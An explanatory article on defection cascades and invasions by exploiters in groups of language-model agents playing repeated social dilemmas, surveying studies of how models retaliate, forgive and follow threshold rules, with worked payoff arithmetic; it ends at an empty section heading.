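# Defection cascades and exploiters in groups of cooperating language-model agents

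## What are defection cascades and invasions by exploiters?

Defection cascades and invasions by exploiters are two ways cooperation breaks down among agents that share a resource or play a game repeatedly. Economists and biologists developed both ideas for people and animals. Researchers now also study them in language-model agents. In these programs, a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, reads a description of a situation and chooses what to do.

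Take five such agents that fish the same lake. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake is full again a month later, so the five can go on like this indefinitely. Then one of them catches 20. The lake refills only to 80 tons, everybody learns who caught what, and the other four must decide what to do next month. (The lake comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built for language models.)

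If the four keep taking 10 tons each while the fifth keeps taking 20, the stock falls to 40 tons by the start of the third month and runs out during that month. If the four match the fifth agent instead, the five try to take 100 tons from a stock of 80, and the lake is empty a month sooner. The four could also cut back to 5 tons each. The total catch would then be 40 tons, and the remaining 40 would double back to 80 each month for as long as the four accept the smaller share.

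### Cascade and invasion

An agent cooperates when it gives up some of its own reward to benefit the group, and defects when it takes a larger reward that leaves the group worse off. An exploiter is an agent that keeps defecting while others cooperate, whether because someone instructed it to, because a script fixes its moves, or because the model tends to defect without being told to.

A defection cascade is a sequence within one game in which one agent's defection leads others to defect, and their defections lead still more agents to defect. In a fishing game, for example, one fisher might double its catch to retaliate against an exploiter. The cascade begins only when another fisher, who would have tolerated one greedy neighbour, stops cooperating after seeing two.

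An invasion occurs when an initially rare strategy spreads through a population because agents that use it get higher payoffs and others copy them, which changes the mix of agents playing. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) imagine people who run AI assistants, compare results, and switch to the set-up of someone who did better. This rule is called payoff-biased imitation. It acts on the whole population, which may contain hundreds of agents even if each game is played in a group of only four.

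The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) makes nearly the same distinction, between iterated games, in which players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves, and evolutionary games, in which higher-scoring players "reproduce" faster.

A defection cascade and an invasion by exploiters can each occur without the other. If all five fishers try to take 20 tons in the second month, the lake is fished out, but no agent has been replaced. The exploiter's strategy will not necessarily spread afterwards either. It caught 20 tons in the first month and, if the five split the remaining 80 equally, 16 more in the second. Its total of 36 tons beats its neighbours' 26, but a fisher on a peaceful lake catches 120 in a year, so an agent that looks beyond its own lake has no reason to imitate the exploiter. If the other four fishers instead take 10 tons whatever happens,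 their behaviour doesn't change and there is no cascade. The exploiter still catches twice as much as each of them while the fish last, and if somebody fills places on the next lake with copies of the most successful fisher, that lake may start with two exploiters.

### Three basic games

Researchers usually strip such situations down to a few simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With a common set of payoffs, the first player's points are:

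| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Some definitions also require mutual cooperation to give each player at least the average of the exploiter's and the victim's payoffs. That condition holds here (3 against 2.5), so two players gain nothing by taking turns exploiting each other.

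The public goods game extends the problem to groups. In the version that Gächter (2006), in *Conditional cooperation*, describes, each of n players receives z tokens and decides how many of them, g, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor α, larger than 1 but smaller than n, and divides it equally among all players, contributors or not. A player's payoff is

z − g + (α/n) × (sum of all contributions).

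With four players, 20 tokens each and α = 2, each contributed token returns half a token to its giver and two tokens to the group as a whole. If all four players give everything, each ends with 40. If one keeps its tokens and the other three give everything, the free rider ends with 50 and the others with 30. A contributor can punish the free rider only by withholding tokens, which reduces the other two contributors' payoffs by exactly as much as the free rider's.

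A common-pool resource, such as the lake, is a stock that regrows but that everyone can deplete. Its sustainability threshold is the largest total harvest after which the stock regrows to its previous level, which is 50 tons when the lake holds 100 and 40 when it holds 80. Unlike in a public goods game, damage carries over between rounds. An empty lake stays empty, whereas a group that has withheld contributions to a public good for ten rounds can resume in the eleventh and get the same payout as before. In the version of Willis and colleagues, a single round in which everyone harvests intensively permanently depletes a full stock. Their modern example is an online service with a limit on total requests, which many AI assistants use at once for different customers. If too many of them use it heavily, it slows down for everyone.

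### What repetition changes

All three games reward defection when played only once. Repetition helps cooperation because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. A player's strategy is its rule for choosing each move. Two strategies, always cooperate and always defect, ignore what the partner does. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever.

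Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, and after every round the game continues with probability δ. A player who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − δ) points in total. A player who defects from the start gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is one half or more. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tell their agents that the chance of another round is 99 percent. At that value, always cooperating earns an expected 300 points and defecting from the start earns 104, ignoring the experimenters' cap of 500 rounds.

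In standard theory, the threat of future punishment cannot sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma between selfish players who know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both players defect. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. John Nash distinguished games with a known last round from open-ended ones, and described the strategy now called grim trigger, in comments on an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Some experiments with language models announce the number of rounds, and in a prisoner's dilemma of that kind, standard theory prescribes defection for a selfish player. Even in an open-ended game, repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium,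 since neither gains by changing alone.

The strategies differ most in how they respond to a single accidental defection. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, its partner defects in the next round, while the first player goes back to cooperating. The two then alternate defections, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Between two grim-trigger players, the same accident ends cooperation for good, and both soon drop to 1 point a round. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 is similarly unforgiving.

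In a larger group, an agent has no single partner to copy. The nearest equivalent is the conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates only if enough others did so before. Gächter describes experiments in which people state in advance how much they would give for each possible average contribution of the others. The experimenters class people as conditional cooperators if they give more as that average rises. Gächter says voluntary cooperation is fragile because these people stop contributing once they meet free riding.

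Willis and colleagues use a simpler rule as a reference point, under which an agent cooperates in the first round and afterwards whenever at least a fixed number of its opponents cooperated in the previous round. Even this rule can produce a cascade, for example in a group of one exploiter and three agents that require three, two and one cooperating opponents respectively. In the first round, each of the three has two cooperating opponents, so the agent that requires three defects in the second round. The agent that requires two then has only one cooperating opponent, and it defects in the third round. This leaves the last agent with none, and it defects in the fourth. If all three had required only one, they would have kept cooperating, and the exploiter would have gained at their expense in every round.

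Defection can also spread between strangers. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that agents who change partners over time can sustain cooperation even when each knows only its own experience, because defecting against one agent brings sanctions from others. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) explain that in the prisoner's dilemma this works through contagion, in which a player who meets a defection defects against all future partners, including innocent ones. In this theory, the threat of a cascade keeps anyone from defecting first, as long as everyone believes it. But the threat can't deter an exploiter that follows a fixed script. Its defections set off the cascade, and the rule that normally protects cooperation then spreads defection through the group.

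*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review, treats invasion as a question of how the share of cooperators changes over time rather than where the equilibrium lies. If a share x of a population always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the rest always defect, and everybody is paired at random, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 1 + 4x. The defector is ahead by 1 + x at every value of x, so imitation drives cooperators out even as the average payoff falls from 3 to 1. The result can reverse if pairing is not random and cooperators mostly meet other cooperators.

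If tit-for-tat players replace the unconditional cooperators and each pair plays ten rounds, a lone exploiter gets 5 points from each partner in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Two tit-for-tat players get 30 each, so the exploiter cannot invade. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors cannot invade either, because it gets 9 points from each partner while the defectors get 10 from each other. Tit-for-tat does better than defection once it makes up more than one seventeenth of the population, about 6 percent. Retaliation ends cooperation within a pair, but here it protects the population. That protection is weaker in games with more than two players, because a player cannot aim its defection at the culprit, and Willis and colleagues accordingly note that strategies like tit-for-tat are harder to apply there.

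### How a language model plays

A language model plays a repeated game entirely through text. Akata and colleagues send the model a prompt that gives the payoff rules in plain sentences, lists the earlier rounds, and includes a question about the next move. The model answers with one letter, F or J, labels that don't hint at which option is cooperative. The experimenters then add both players' moves and scores to the record and send the longer prompt for the next round.

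The model's parameters stay the same from round to round, so earlier play can affect its decisions only through the record in the prompt. The experimenter controls that record, and can therefore manipulate the model's memory more cleanly than a human player's. Liu and colleagues vary the history length, the number of past rounds an agent can see when it decides, from 0 to 80. In another condition, they replace the real record with an invented one full of cooperation while keeping the prompt the same length.

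An agent with a history length of zero cannot play tit-for-tat, because it has no record of the other player's last move to copy. When agents fish from a shared lake, it may still react to the past, since it can infer from a stock of 80 tons that somebody overfished, though not who.

The set-ups also differ in ways that affect how agents can react to one another. Liu and colleagues ask the model to reason in writing before it decides, and they use self-play, in which the same model controls every player. In GovSim, the agents submit their catches privately, and the simulation then publishes each one. The agents discuss the catches freely before the next month, so they can complain to an exploiter or bargain with it. Willis and colleagues allow no messages and reveal only how many players cooperated in the previous round. They also use the model only before play begins. It describes a strategy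 in words, then turns the description into a short program that makes all the moves. The program can respond to what others do, but only in ways the model provided for in advance.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) warns that a prompt stating both a group target and a fixed number of rounds may suggest an equal split of the burden, and an agent that merely reproduces the split will look cooperative. The same could happen on the lake. An agent that divides 50 tons by five and catches 10 has not shown that it is cooperating, and it may go on catching 10 when a neighbour takes 20.

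### Three causes of collapse

Suppose an experimenter finds that a lake with an exploiter in it was empty by the end of the second month. Three different causes could produce this same survival time. The first is the exploiter's own catch. If it takes 40 tons a month, the lake runs out by then even if the other four keep taking 10 each. The second is the others' reaction, as when an exploiter takes only 20 tons and the rest match it. The third is selection. If imitation after an earlier game has put two exploiters on the lake, each taking 20 tons, the stock falls to 60 after one month and cannot meet the next month's demand for 70, even though the other three do not react.

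The damage an exploiter does alone, the other agents' reaction to it, and selection among strategies each require a different comparison. Simple arithmetic gives the direct damage, as does a run in which scripts hold the other agents' catches fixed. To measure the reaction, the experimenter has to compare the other agents' moves with those of the same agents in a group without an exploiter, since a group may drift into overfishing even without one. Selection can be seen only by counting which strategies are present over several games. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* likewise separates the question of whether an agent responds to the others in its group from the question of which tendencies spread when higher earners multiply.

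An observer can learn little about an agent from a single move. Gächter points out that a free rider who expects nothing from others looks exactly like a pessimistic conditional cooperator, because both contribute zero. An observer can tell them apart only when the others change what they do, since only the conditional cooperator will respond.

The causes can also counteract each other. When the four fishers cut back to 5 tons, they save the lake from the exploiter's overfishing, and no cascade starts. But over twelve months the exploiter lands 240 tons while each of the four lands 65, which makes the exploiter the obvious agent to copy.

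## How do language-model agents respond when a partner defects?

Retaliation is easiest to see between two players, because the victim of a defection knows who defected and can retaliate against that player alone. Most experiments on the question therefore use the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They show that many language models respond to a defection by defecting. They show much less about how the models respond if the partner then resumes cooperating, and that response determines whether a single defection disrupts cooperation for one round or for the rest of the game.

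### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

In the best-known experiment, by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 never went back to cooperating after its partner defected once. It played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a script that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

Akata and colleagues then checked whether the wording of the prompt had produced this behaviour. Changing the order of the two options, relabelling them with numbers or other letters, and counting the payoffs in points, dollars or coins made no difference. Information about the partner did change GPT-4's behaviour. When told that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. When told only that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, it was cooperating again by round three. The idea of mentioning mistakes came from research on people, who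 forgive more readily if they know that others can err.

Akata and colleagues call GPT-4's play "unforgiving" because it keeps defecting after a scripted partner defects once and then cooperates. The label fits the moves, but the script never retaliates, so permanent defection is also the most profitable response. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating over the last nine rounds earns 27 points and defecting earns 45. The moves therefore can't distinguish an agent that bears a grudge from one that has found an easy victim. The number of rounds was also known, so defection is the rational choice under standard theory anyway, as Akata and colleagues point out.

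GPT-4's responses to the two remarks about its partner don't settle whether it was playing only for points. Once it knew the partner's script, it defected throughout, as an agent seeking points would. But when told that partners sometimes make mistakes, it gave up the extra points from defecting, which such an agent would have no reason to do, since this partner kept cooperating regardless. GPT-4 may have treated the partner's defection as an accident, or it may have taken the sentence about mistakes as a hint that it should forgive.

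A better test would use a partner that defects in round one and plays tit-for-tat from then on, a strategy game theorists call suspicious tit-for-tat. If the model cooperates in round one, the partner cooperates in round two. An agent trying to maximize its points should then cooperate through round nine and defect in round ten, which earns it 29 points from round two onwards. An agent that never forgives would defect throughout those rounds and earn 5 points in round two and 1 in each of the remaining eight, for a total of 13, or 16 fewer. The two explanations therefore predict different moves from round two.

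### Older models against random partners

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tested Llama 2 and Llama 3, two open models from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. All three are now several generations old. Their partners chose at random, with a fixed probability of cooperating that ranged from 0 to 1, and each game lasted 100 rounds. The experimenters repeated every game 100 times, and they quizzed the models on the rules and the record to make sure that they could follow the game. They showed only the last ten rounds in the prompt, because Llama 2, given the full history, drifted back to cooperating with a partner that always defected. (How the length of the record affects cooperation is the subject of a later section.)

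The models differed widely in how much defection they tolerated. Llama 3 almost always cooperated with partners that never defected, but it cooperated in less than 30 percent of rounds with any other partner. Llama 2 hardly cooperated with partners that cooperated less than 40 percent of the time, then switched quickly to cooperation once partners cooperated more than 60 or 70 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 percent of rounds even with hostile partners, and it did not cooperate fully with a partner that always cooperated.

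Fontana and colleagues also estimated which known strategy best fits each record of play. Llama 3 was closest to grim trigger at every level of partner hostility. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were closest to grim trigger against hostile partners and to unconditional cooperation when the partner cooperated more than about 60 percent of the time. No model in any condition combined the three traits of tit-for-tat, which never defects first, retaliates at once and forgives.

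The match to grim trigger is plausible for Llama 3. If a partner cooperates 90 percent of the time, its first defection comes after ten rounds on average, so a grim-trigger player would cooperate in about ten rounds out of a hundred. But a random partner doesn't react to the other player's moves, so defecting in every round earns the most points. This experiment, like the one with GPT-4, therefore can't distinguish retaliation from exploitation. It can identify leniency, because steady cooperation with a partner that cooperates 80 percent of the time earns 2.4 points a round, while steady defection earns 4.2. Trying to earn more points therefore can't explain why Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating.

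### Why never forgiving can be rational

Call the four payoffs T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector; in the usual example they are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation then earns R/(1 − δ) and defection T + δP/(1 − δ), where δ is again the probability of another round. Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperation is at least as good when

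R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, which matches the threshold of one half in the earlier example. The worse mutual defection is relative to mutual cooperation, the less future interaction is needed to keep a selfish partner cooperating.

Tit-for-tat deters defection less than grim trigger does because its punishment is milder. It returns to cooperation as soon as the partner does, so a player can defect once and take only one round of punishment. This gains T − R = 2 points now and loses R − S = 3 in the next round, if there is one. Defecting once is therefore worthwhile whenever δ is below two thirds. If δ is 0.6, for example, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating expects 7.8 points from a tit-for-tat partner, against 7.5 for steady cooperation, though grim trigger would still deter defection.

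Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which language models played each other and ten scripted strategies for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models knew the chance that a match would end after each round. The threat of permanent retaliation was enough to deter a selfish player when that chance was 10 or 25 percent (δ of 0.9 or 0.75), but too weak when it was 75 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played much as the theory recommends, cooperating in 85 percent of its moves in the longest matches and 2 percent in the shortest. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88 percent of its moves in the longest matches and 96 percent in the shortest.

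All of this assumes that nobody defects by accident. After one accidental defection, two grim-trigger players drop permanently from 3 points a round to 1, while two tit-for-tat players alternate defections and average 2.5. If δ is 0.9, an average of nine more rounds follow, so each grim-trigger player can expect to lose 18 points and each tit-for-tat player 4.5.

Tit-for-tat does worse if mistakes keep happening. While two players are alternating, another mistake is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to leave both defecting, and mutual defection lasts until a further mistake restarts the alternation. Over a long match with rare mistakes, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection, for an average of 2.25 points a round. Two grim-trigger players end up averaging about 1 point a round.

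Generous tit-for-tat avoids most of this loss by sometimes forgiving a defection. The version that Payne and Alloui-Cros use forgives 10 percent of the time. After a mistake between two such players, an average of nine more one-sided defections follow before one of them forgives. If they forgave a third of the time, the average would be two.

More forgiveness ends a cycle of retaliation sooner, but it also reduces the penalty for deliberate defection. If a player forgives with probability g, a partner who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points and expects to lose 3(1 − g) in the next round. In a long match, the loss outweighs the gain only if g is below one third. With a 10 percent chance that the match ends each round, the limit falls to about 26 percent. The best response to a defection therefore depends on how likely it is to have been an accident and how soon the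 game will end, and it's hard to judge whether a model is too harsh or too soft without knowing both.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. If one of two players following it defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating. The strategy is weak against a partner that always defects, because it cooperates every second round. At these payoffs, that partner averages 3 points a round, the same as it would get by cooperating.

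### Retaliation in newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides the widest set of recent results. It reports how often each of 25 models cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected, combining results from ten kinds of social dilemma, including the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games.

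| Developer | Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
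| OpenAI | GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Six of these models usually cooperate with a partner that cooperates, but almost never right after a partner defects. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely cooperate in either case, so a partner's defection has little effect on their behavior. Llama 3.3 cooperates slightly more after a defection, which fits no standard strategy. Models from the same company can differ as much as models from different companies, as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Nano do.

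Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and likens them to grim trigger, while he classes the Claude models with tit-for-tat. The rates of cooperation right after a defection don't support that distinction, because both strategies always defect at that point, so a rate near zero fits either one. He also calls GPT-4.1 a reciprocator, though its rate of 1.5 percent is lower than the 2.8 percent of Gemini 3 Pro, which he calls a grudge-holder.

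Some of the opponents are scripts that always defect, and refusing to cooperate with those is good play. The newest models faced only scripts and played each one once per game, so a difference of a few percentage points between these models means little.

Affonso tells the agents the number of rounds in advance, and Gemini 3 Pro cooperates in more than half of its decisions through round nine but in none in round ten, the last. This drop suggests calculation more than resentment, because an agent trying to maximize its points would defect in a round it knew was the last. Claude Opus 4.6, however, still cooperates 57 percent of the time in the final round, when nobody can punish it for defecting.

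### Which models return to cooperation

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only after a round in which the player defected and its partner cooperated. Tit-for-tat then cooperates, while grim trigger keeps defecting. Payne and Alloui-Cros report this case separately. In the tournament summarised below, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played one another, a random player and a script that tries to infer its opponent's strategy. The first four rows give the values that follow from the strategies' rules.

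| Chance of cooperating next | After cooperating with a defector | After defecting against a cooperator | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |

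None of the three models plays a textbook strategy. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes closest to grim trigger. It retaliates nine times out of ten and accepts about one peace offer in six. Right after being exploited, Claude 3 Haiku is more lenient than any of the four rules, but it makes peace less reliably than tit-for-tat.

These rates also show which models a player could safely defect against. In a long match, a player that defects once and then cooperates steadily gains 2 points from the defection and loses 3 for each round in which the model defects in return. If the rates in the table held throughout the match, Claude 3 Haiku would defect in return for about 0.6 rounds on average, GPT-4o mini for 1.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for nearly 6. The player would lose 1.7, 4.9 and 17 points respectively, so it would come out ahead only against Claude 3 Haiku, by about 0.3 points. A model that reads the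 whole record might well stop forgiving a player that keeps defecting, so the calculation is more reliable for a first defection than for repeated ones.

Forgiveness rates vary with a model's opponents. GPT-4o mini forgave 47 percent of exploitative defections in this tournament, but only 15.5 percent in one where most opponents were scripts and matches were equally likely to end. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 9.1 and 3.4 percent. In another tournament, which repeatedly put a random player back into the field, forgiveness rose from 15.5 to 23.4 percent for GPT-4o mini and from 3.4 to 11 percent for Gemini. The theory of noise predicts such an increase. But each tournament ran only once, and changing the field also changes which defections a model meets, so the models may not have adapted to noise at all.

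*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) tested adaptation more directly by switching the partner's strategy mid-match, and the models responded within a few rounds. Against 240 classical strategies, they were also slow to defect first, quick to retaliate and willing to forgive. Responding when a hostile partner turns friendly rules out grim trigger, but responding to the opposite change is consistent with every retaliatory strategy in the table.

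A model can also commit to a response before play starts. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) had models from four Chinese companies write complete strategies in prose, some deliberately cooperative and some aggressive. Another model turned all the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. When both strategies in a match came from the same model, the cooperative program cooperated against the aggressive one in 37 percent of rounds for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 33 percent for GLM-5.1, 29 percent for Kimi K2.5 and 0.1 percent for Qwen3-Max.

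Most of this large difference probably comes from how the aggressive programs behaved, rather than from how forgiving the cooperative ones were. Qwen3-Max's aggressive programs never cooperated, and its cooperative programs cooperated with them 0.1 percent of the time, or one round in 1,000, as both tit-for-tat and grim trigger would. The other three models' aggressive programs cooperated with the cooperative ones 28 to 32 percent of the time, so a program that merely copied its opponent would have cooperated about as often. Only DeepSeek's cooperative programs clearly cooperated more than their opponents did.

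### How much of it is a response

A model that defects after its partner defects may be reacting to the partner or continuing what it was already doing. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using 10,000 ten-round games in which small and mid-sized models each played a copy of themselves. It defines reciprocity as how much the partner's last move shifts a model's chance of cooperating, averaged over the model's own last move. Persistence is how much the model's own last move shifts that chance, averaged over the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on persistence.

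Persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five models, though only slightly so in Claude Haiku 4.5. Reciprocity was positive in four models and negative in Qwen3, which cooperated somewhat less after its partner had cooperated. Every agent in these games was also instructed to be cooperative or selfish, which may have made its moves more uniform. Without such instructions, reciprocity can exceed persistence. Calculated from the rates that Payne and Alloui-Cros report, persistence was 0.49 and reciprocity 0.34 in GPT-4o mini, but 0.39 and 0.45 in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

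Han and colleagues also multiplied all payoffs by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Depending on the multiplier, the cooperation rate still ranged from 27 to 91 percent for Grok 4.20, a model from xAI, and from 37 to 45 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. A cooperation rate measured with one set of payoffs may therefore not carry over to another, even if the dilemma is the same.

An agent's persistence affects how much harm a mistake does. An agent that mostly repeats its own last move may keep cooperating after a partner's first defection, but once it has started to defect, the partner's return to cooperation does little to make it cooperate again.

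## When does one defection spread through a group?

In a public goods game, a player can't punish one defector without hurting everyone else. In the earlier example of four players with 20 tokens each, the exploiter ends a round with 50 tokens and the three contributors with 30 each. If one contributor then keeps its tokens in protest, the exploiter drops to 40, but the two remaining contributors drop to 20 each.

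The protester's payoff rises from 30 to 40. A second free rider would make the same move and gain the same amount, so the others may be unable to tell the difference even if they know who did what. In the games of Willis and colleagues, each player learns only how many others cooperated, so punishment of one defector looks to everyone else like more defection, and they may respond to it in turn.

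### Thresholds

Whether they respond depends on how much defection each tolerates. Willis and colleagues write CC(n) for the conditional rule described earlier, where a player cooperates only if at least n opponents cooperated in the previous round. With two players, CC(1) is tit-for-tat. With four, a CC(3) player cooperates only if all three opponents did, while a CC(1) player needs only one to have cooperated.

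If a permanent defector joins three CC(3) players, each of the three sees two cooperating opponents in round one, which is one too few, and cooperation ends in round two. Three CC(2) players would also see two cooperating opponents, but they would keep cooperating, so the defection would not spread. If the defector instead joins one player of each kind, the other players stop cooperating one by one, as in the cascade described earlier. The table also shows each player's tokens for the round.

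| Round | Exploiter | CC(3) | CC(2) | CC(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 50 | cooperates, 30 | cooperates, 30 | cooperates, 30 |
| 2 | defects, 40 | defects, 40 | cooperates, 20 | cooperates, 20 |
| 3 | defects, 30 | defects, 30 | defects, 30 | cooperates, 10 |
| 4 onwards | defects, 20 | defects, 20 | defects, 20 | defects, 20 |

The CC(2) player would have tolerated the exploiter indefinitely, but it leaves because the CC(3) player left. If a second CC(2) player replaced the CC(3) player, nobody would leave.

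The average threshold therefore does not reliably predict what a group will do. It is 2 both in the group that collapses one player at a time and in the group of three CC(2) players that never reacts. The outcome depends on whether the group contains a set of m players who each require at most m − 1 cooperating opponents. Such a set can keep cooperating whatever the rest do, and a cascade that starts from full cooperation stops when it reaches the largest one. Three CC(2) players form such a set. A group with thresholds of 3, 2 and 1 contains none, while in a group with thresholds of 3, 1 and 1 the last two players keep cooperating with each other.

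Strict thresholds deter deliberate exploitation. Over 20 rounds, the length that Willis and colleagues use, an exploiter collects 430 tokens beside three CC(3) players and 460 in the mixed group, less than the 800 it would have collected by cooperating. Beside three of the more tolerant CC(2) players it collects 1,000, so it gains by defecting. But if the exploiter follows a script and can't be deterred, the CC(2) players do better than the CC(3) players, collecting 600 tokens each instead of 410.

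Strict groups also recover poorly from accidental defections. After one accident, a pair of tit-for-tat players still cooperates in half of its moves. But if one of four CC(3) players defects by accident, the other three defect in the next round. The player that slipped cooperates in that round because it saw three cooperators, but one cooperator is too few to meet anyone's threshold, so all four defect in every round after that. Four CC(2) players all cooperate again in the round after the same accident.

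### The rules that models write

Knowing each agent's threshold would help predict a cascade. Willis and colleagues come closest to measuring it, because their agents are programs written before play begins, which the researchers can test on any history of play. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the programs. Half of the prompts called for a cooperative attitude, using words such as "prosocial" or "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. Each model wrote 512 programs per attitude for each of three games, 9,216 in all. The researchers discarded programs that didn't run but kept those with bad strategic logic, because a user's assistant might contain the same mistakes.

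In a four-player game, the number of cooperating opponents in any round is 0, 1, 2 or 3. A seven-round game therefore has one possible history before round one, four before round two, sixteen before round three and 4,096 before round seven, for a total of 5,461 across all rounds. Willis and colleagues ran every program 30 times on each history, because some programs choose at random, and recorded how often it cooperated. They call the list of 5,461 numbers a behavioural fingerprint. Simple rules such as CC(1) also have fingerprints, so the researchers could plot them on the same map as the programs and see which rule a model's programs lie closest to.

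In the public goods game, the cooperative programs from Claude and GPT are centred closest to CC(1), and Gemini's closest to CC(3). Taken at face value, this means that one exploiter grouped with three typical Gemini programs would end cooperation in round two, while three typical Claude or GPT programs would keep cooperating. For Claude and GPT, results from games that mix a model's cooperative and selfish programs are consistent with this. Total payoffs collapse only when the cooperative share falls to about 40 percent, which suggests that the cooperative programs keep cooperating as long as a sizeable minority does.

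The match is loose, however. Over all histories, a CC(1) player cooperates about 75 percent of the time, a CC(2) player 50 percent and a CC(3) player 25 percent. The cooperative programs average 68 percent for Claude, 67 percent for GPT and 39 percent for Gemini, so by this measure Gemini's are about midway between CC(3) and CC(2). Three quarters of the histories are also for the seventh and last round, so a program that tolerates every defection until then but always defects in the last round would look like a habitual defector.

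The programs within each set also vary a great deal. Willis and colleagues measure the distance between fingerprints on a scale where lists of random numbers lie 1 apart. Two cooperative programs that the same model wrote for the public goods game, from much the same instruction, lie 1.3 apart on average. CC(1) and CC(2), whose thresholds are one step apart, differ by about as much (1.2). The difference between the programs may not be in their thresholds, but if some of it is, a group of three Claude programs can contain a strict player whose exit leads the others to stop cooperating, even though the average Claude program is tolerant.

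### Reacting to the stock

In the resource game, the programs seem to respond little to what other players do. Willis and colleagues read a number of the programs and conclude that their behavior depends mainly on how much of the stock remains. One agent's defection can still affect the others after a delay, because it reduces the stock.

Each of four players in this game takes either an eighth of the current stock (restraint) or a quarter (intensive harvesting). With one exploiter and three restrained players, three eighths of the stock remain after the first harvest, and the stock regrows to 84 percent of capacity by the start of round two. It falls to 75 percent by the start of round three and 68 percent by the start of round four. If nobody changes behaviour, it levels off at about 44 percent, so the group can keep harvesting indefinitely with one exploiter, though it harvests less.

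Now suppose the three programs show restraint while the stock is above 70 percent and harvest intensively below that, to get something before it runs out. In round four, all four players each take a quarter of the stock and nothing remains to regrow, although none of the three programs has checked another player's move. Even one such program among the three would eventually destroy the stock, because two intensive harvesters leave only a quarter of it each round, and that quarter can at most triple.

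A program can instead respond to scarcity by harvesting less. The selfish Claude programs appear to do this, since they harvest heavily at first and cooperate more in later rounds, when the stock is probably low. Whether a falling stock spreads defection or contains it depends on how the model wrote the program to respond to a low stock.

### When others' defection is a reason to contribute

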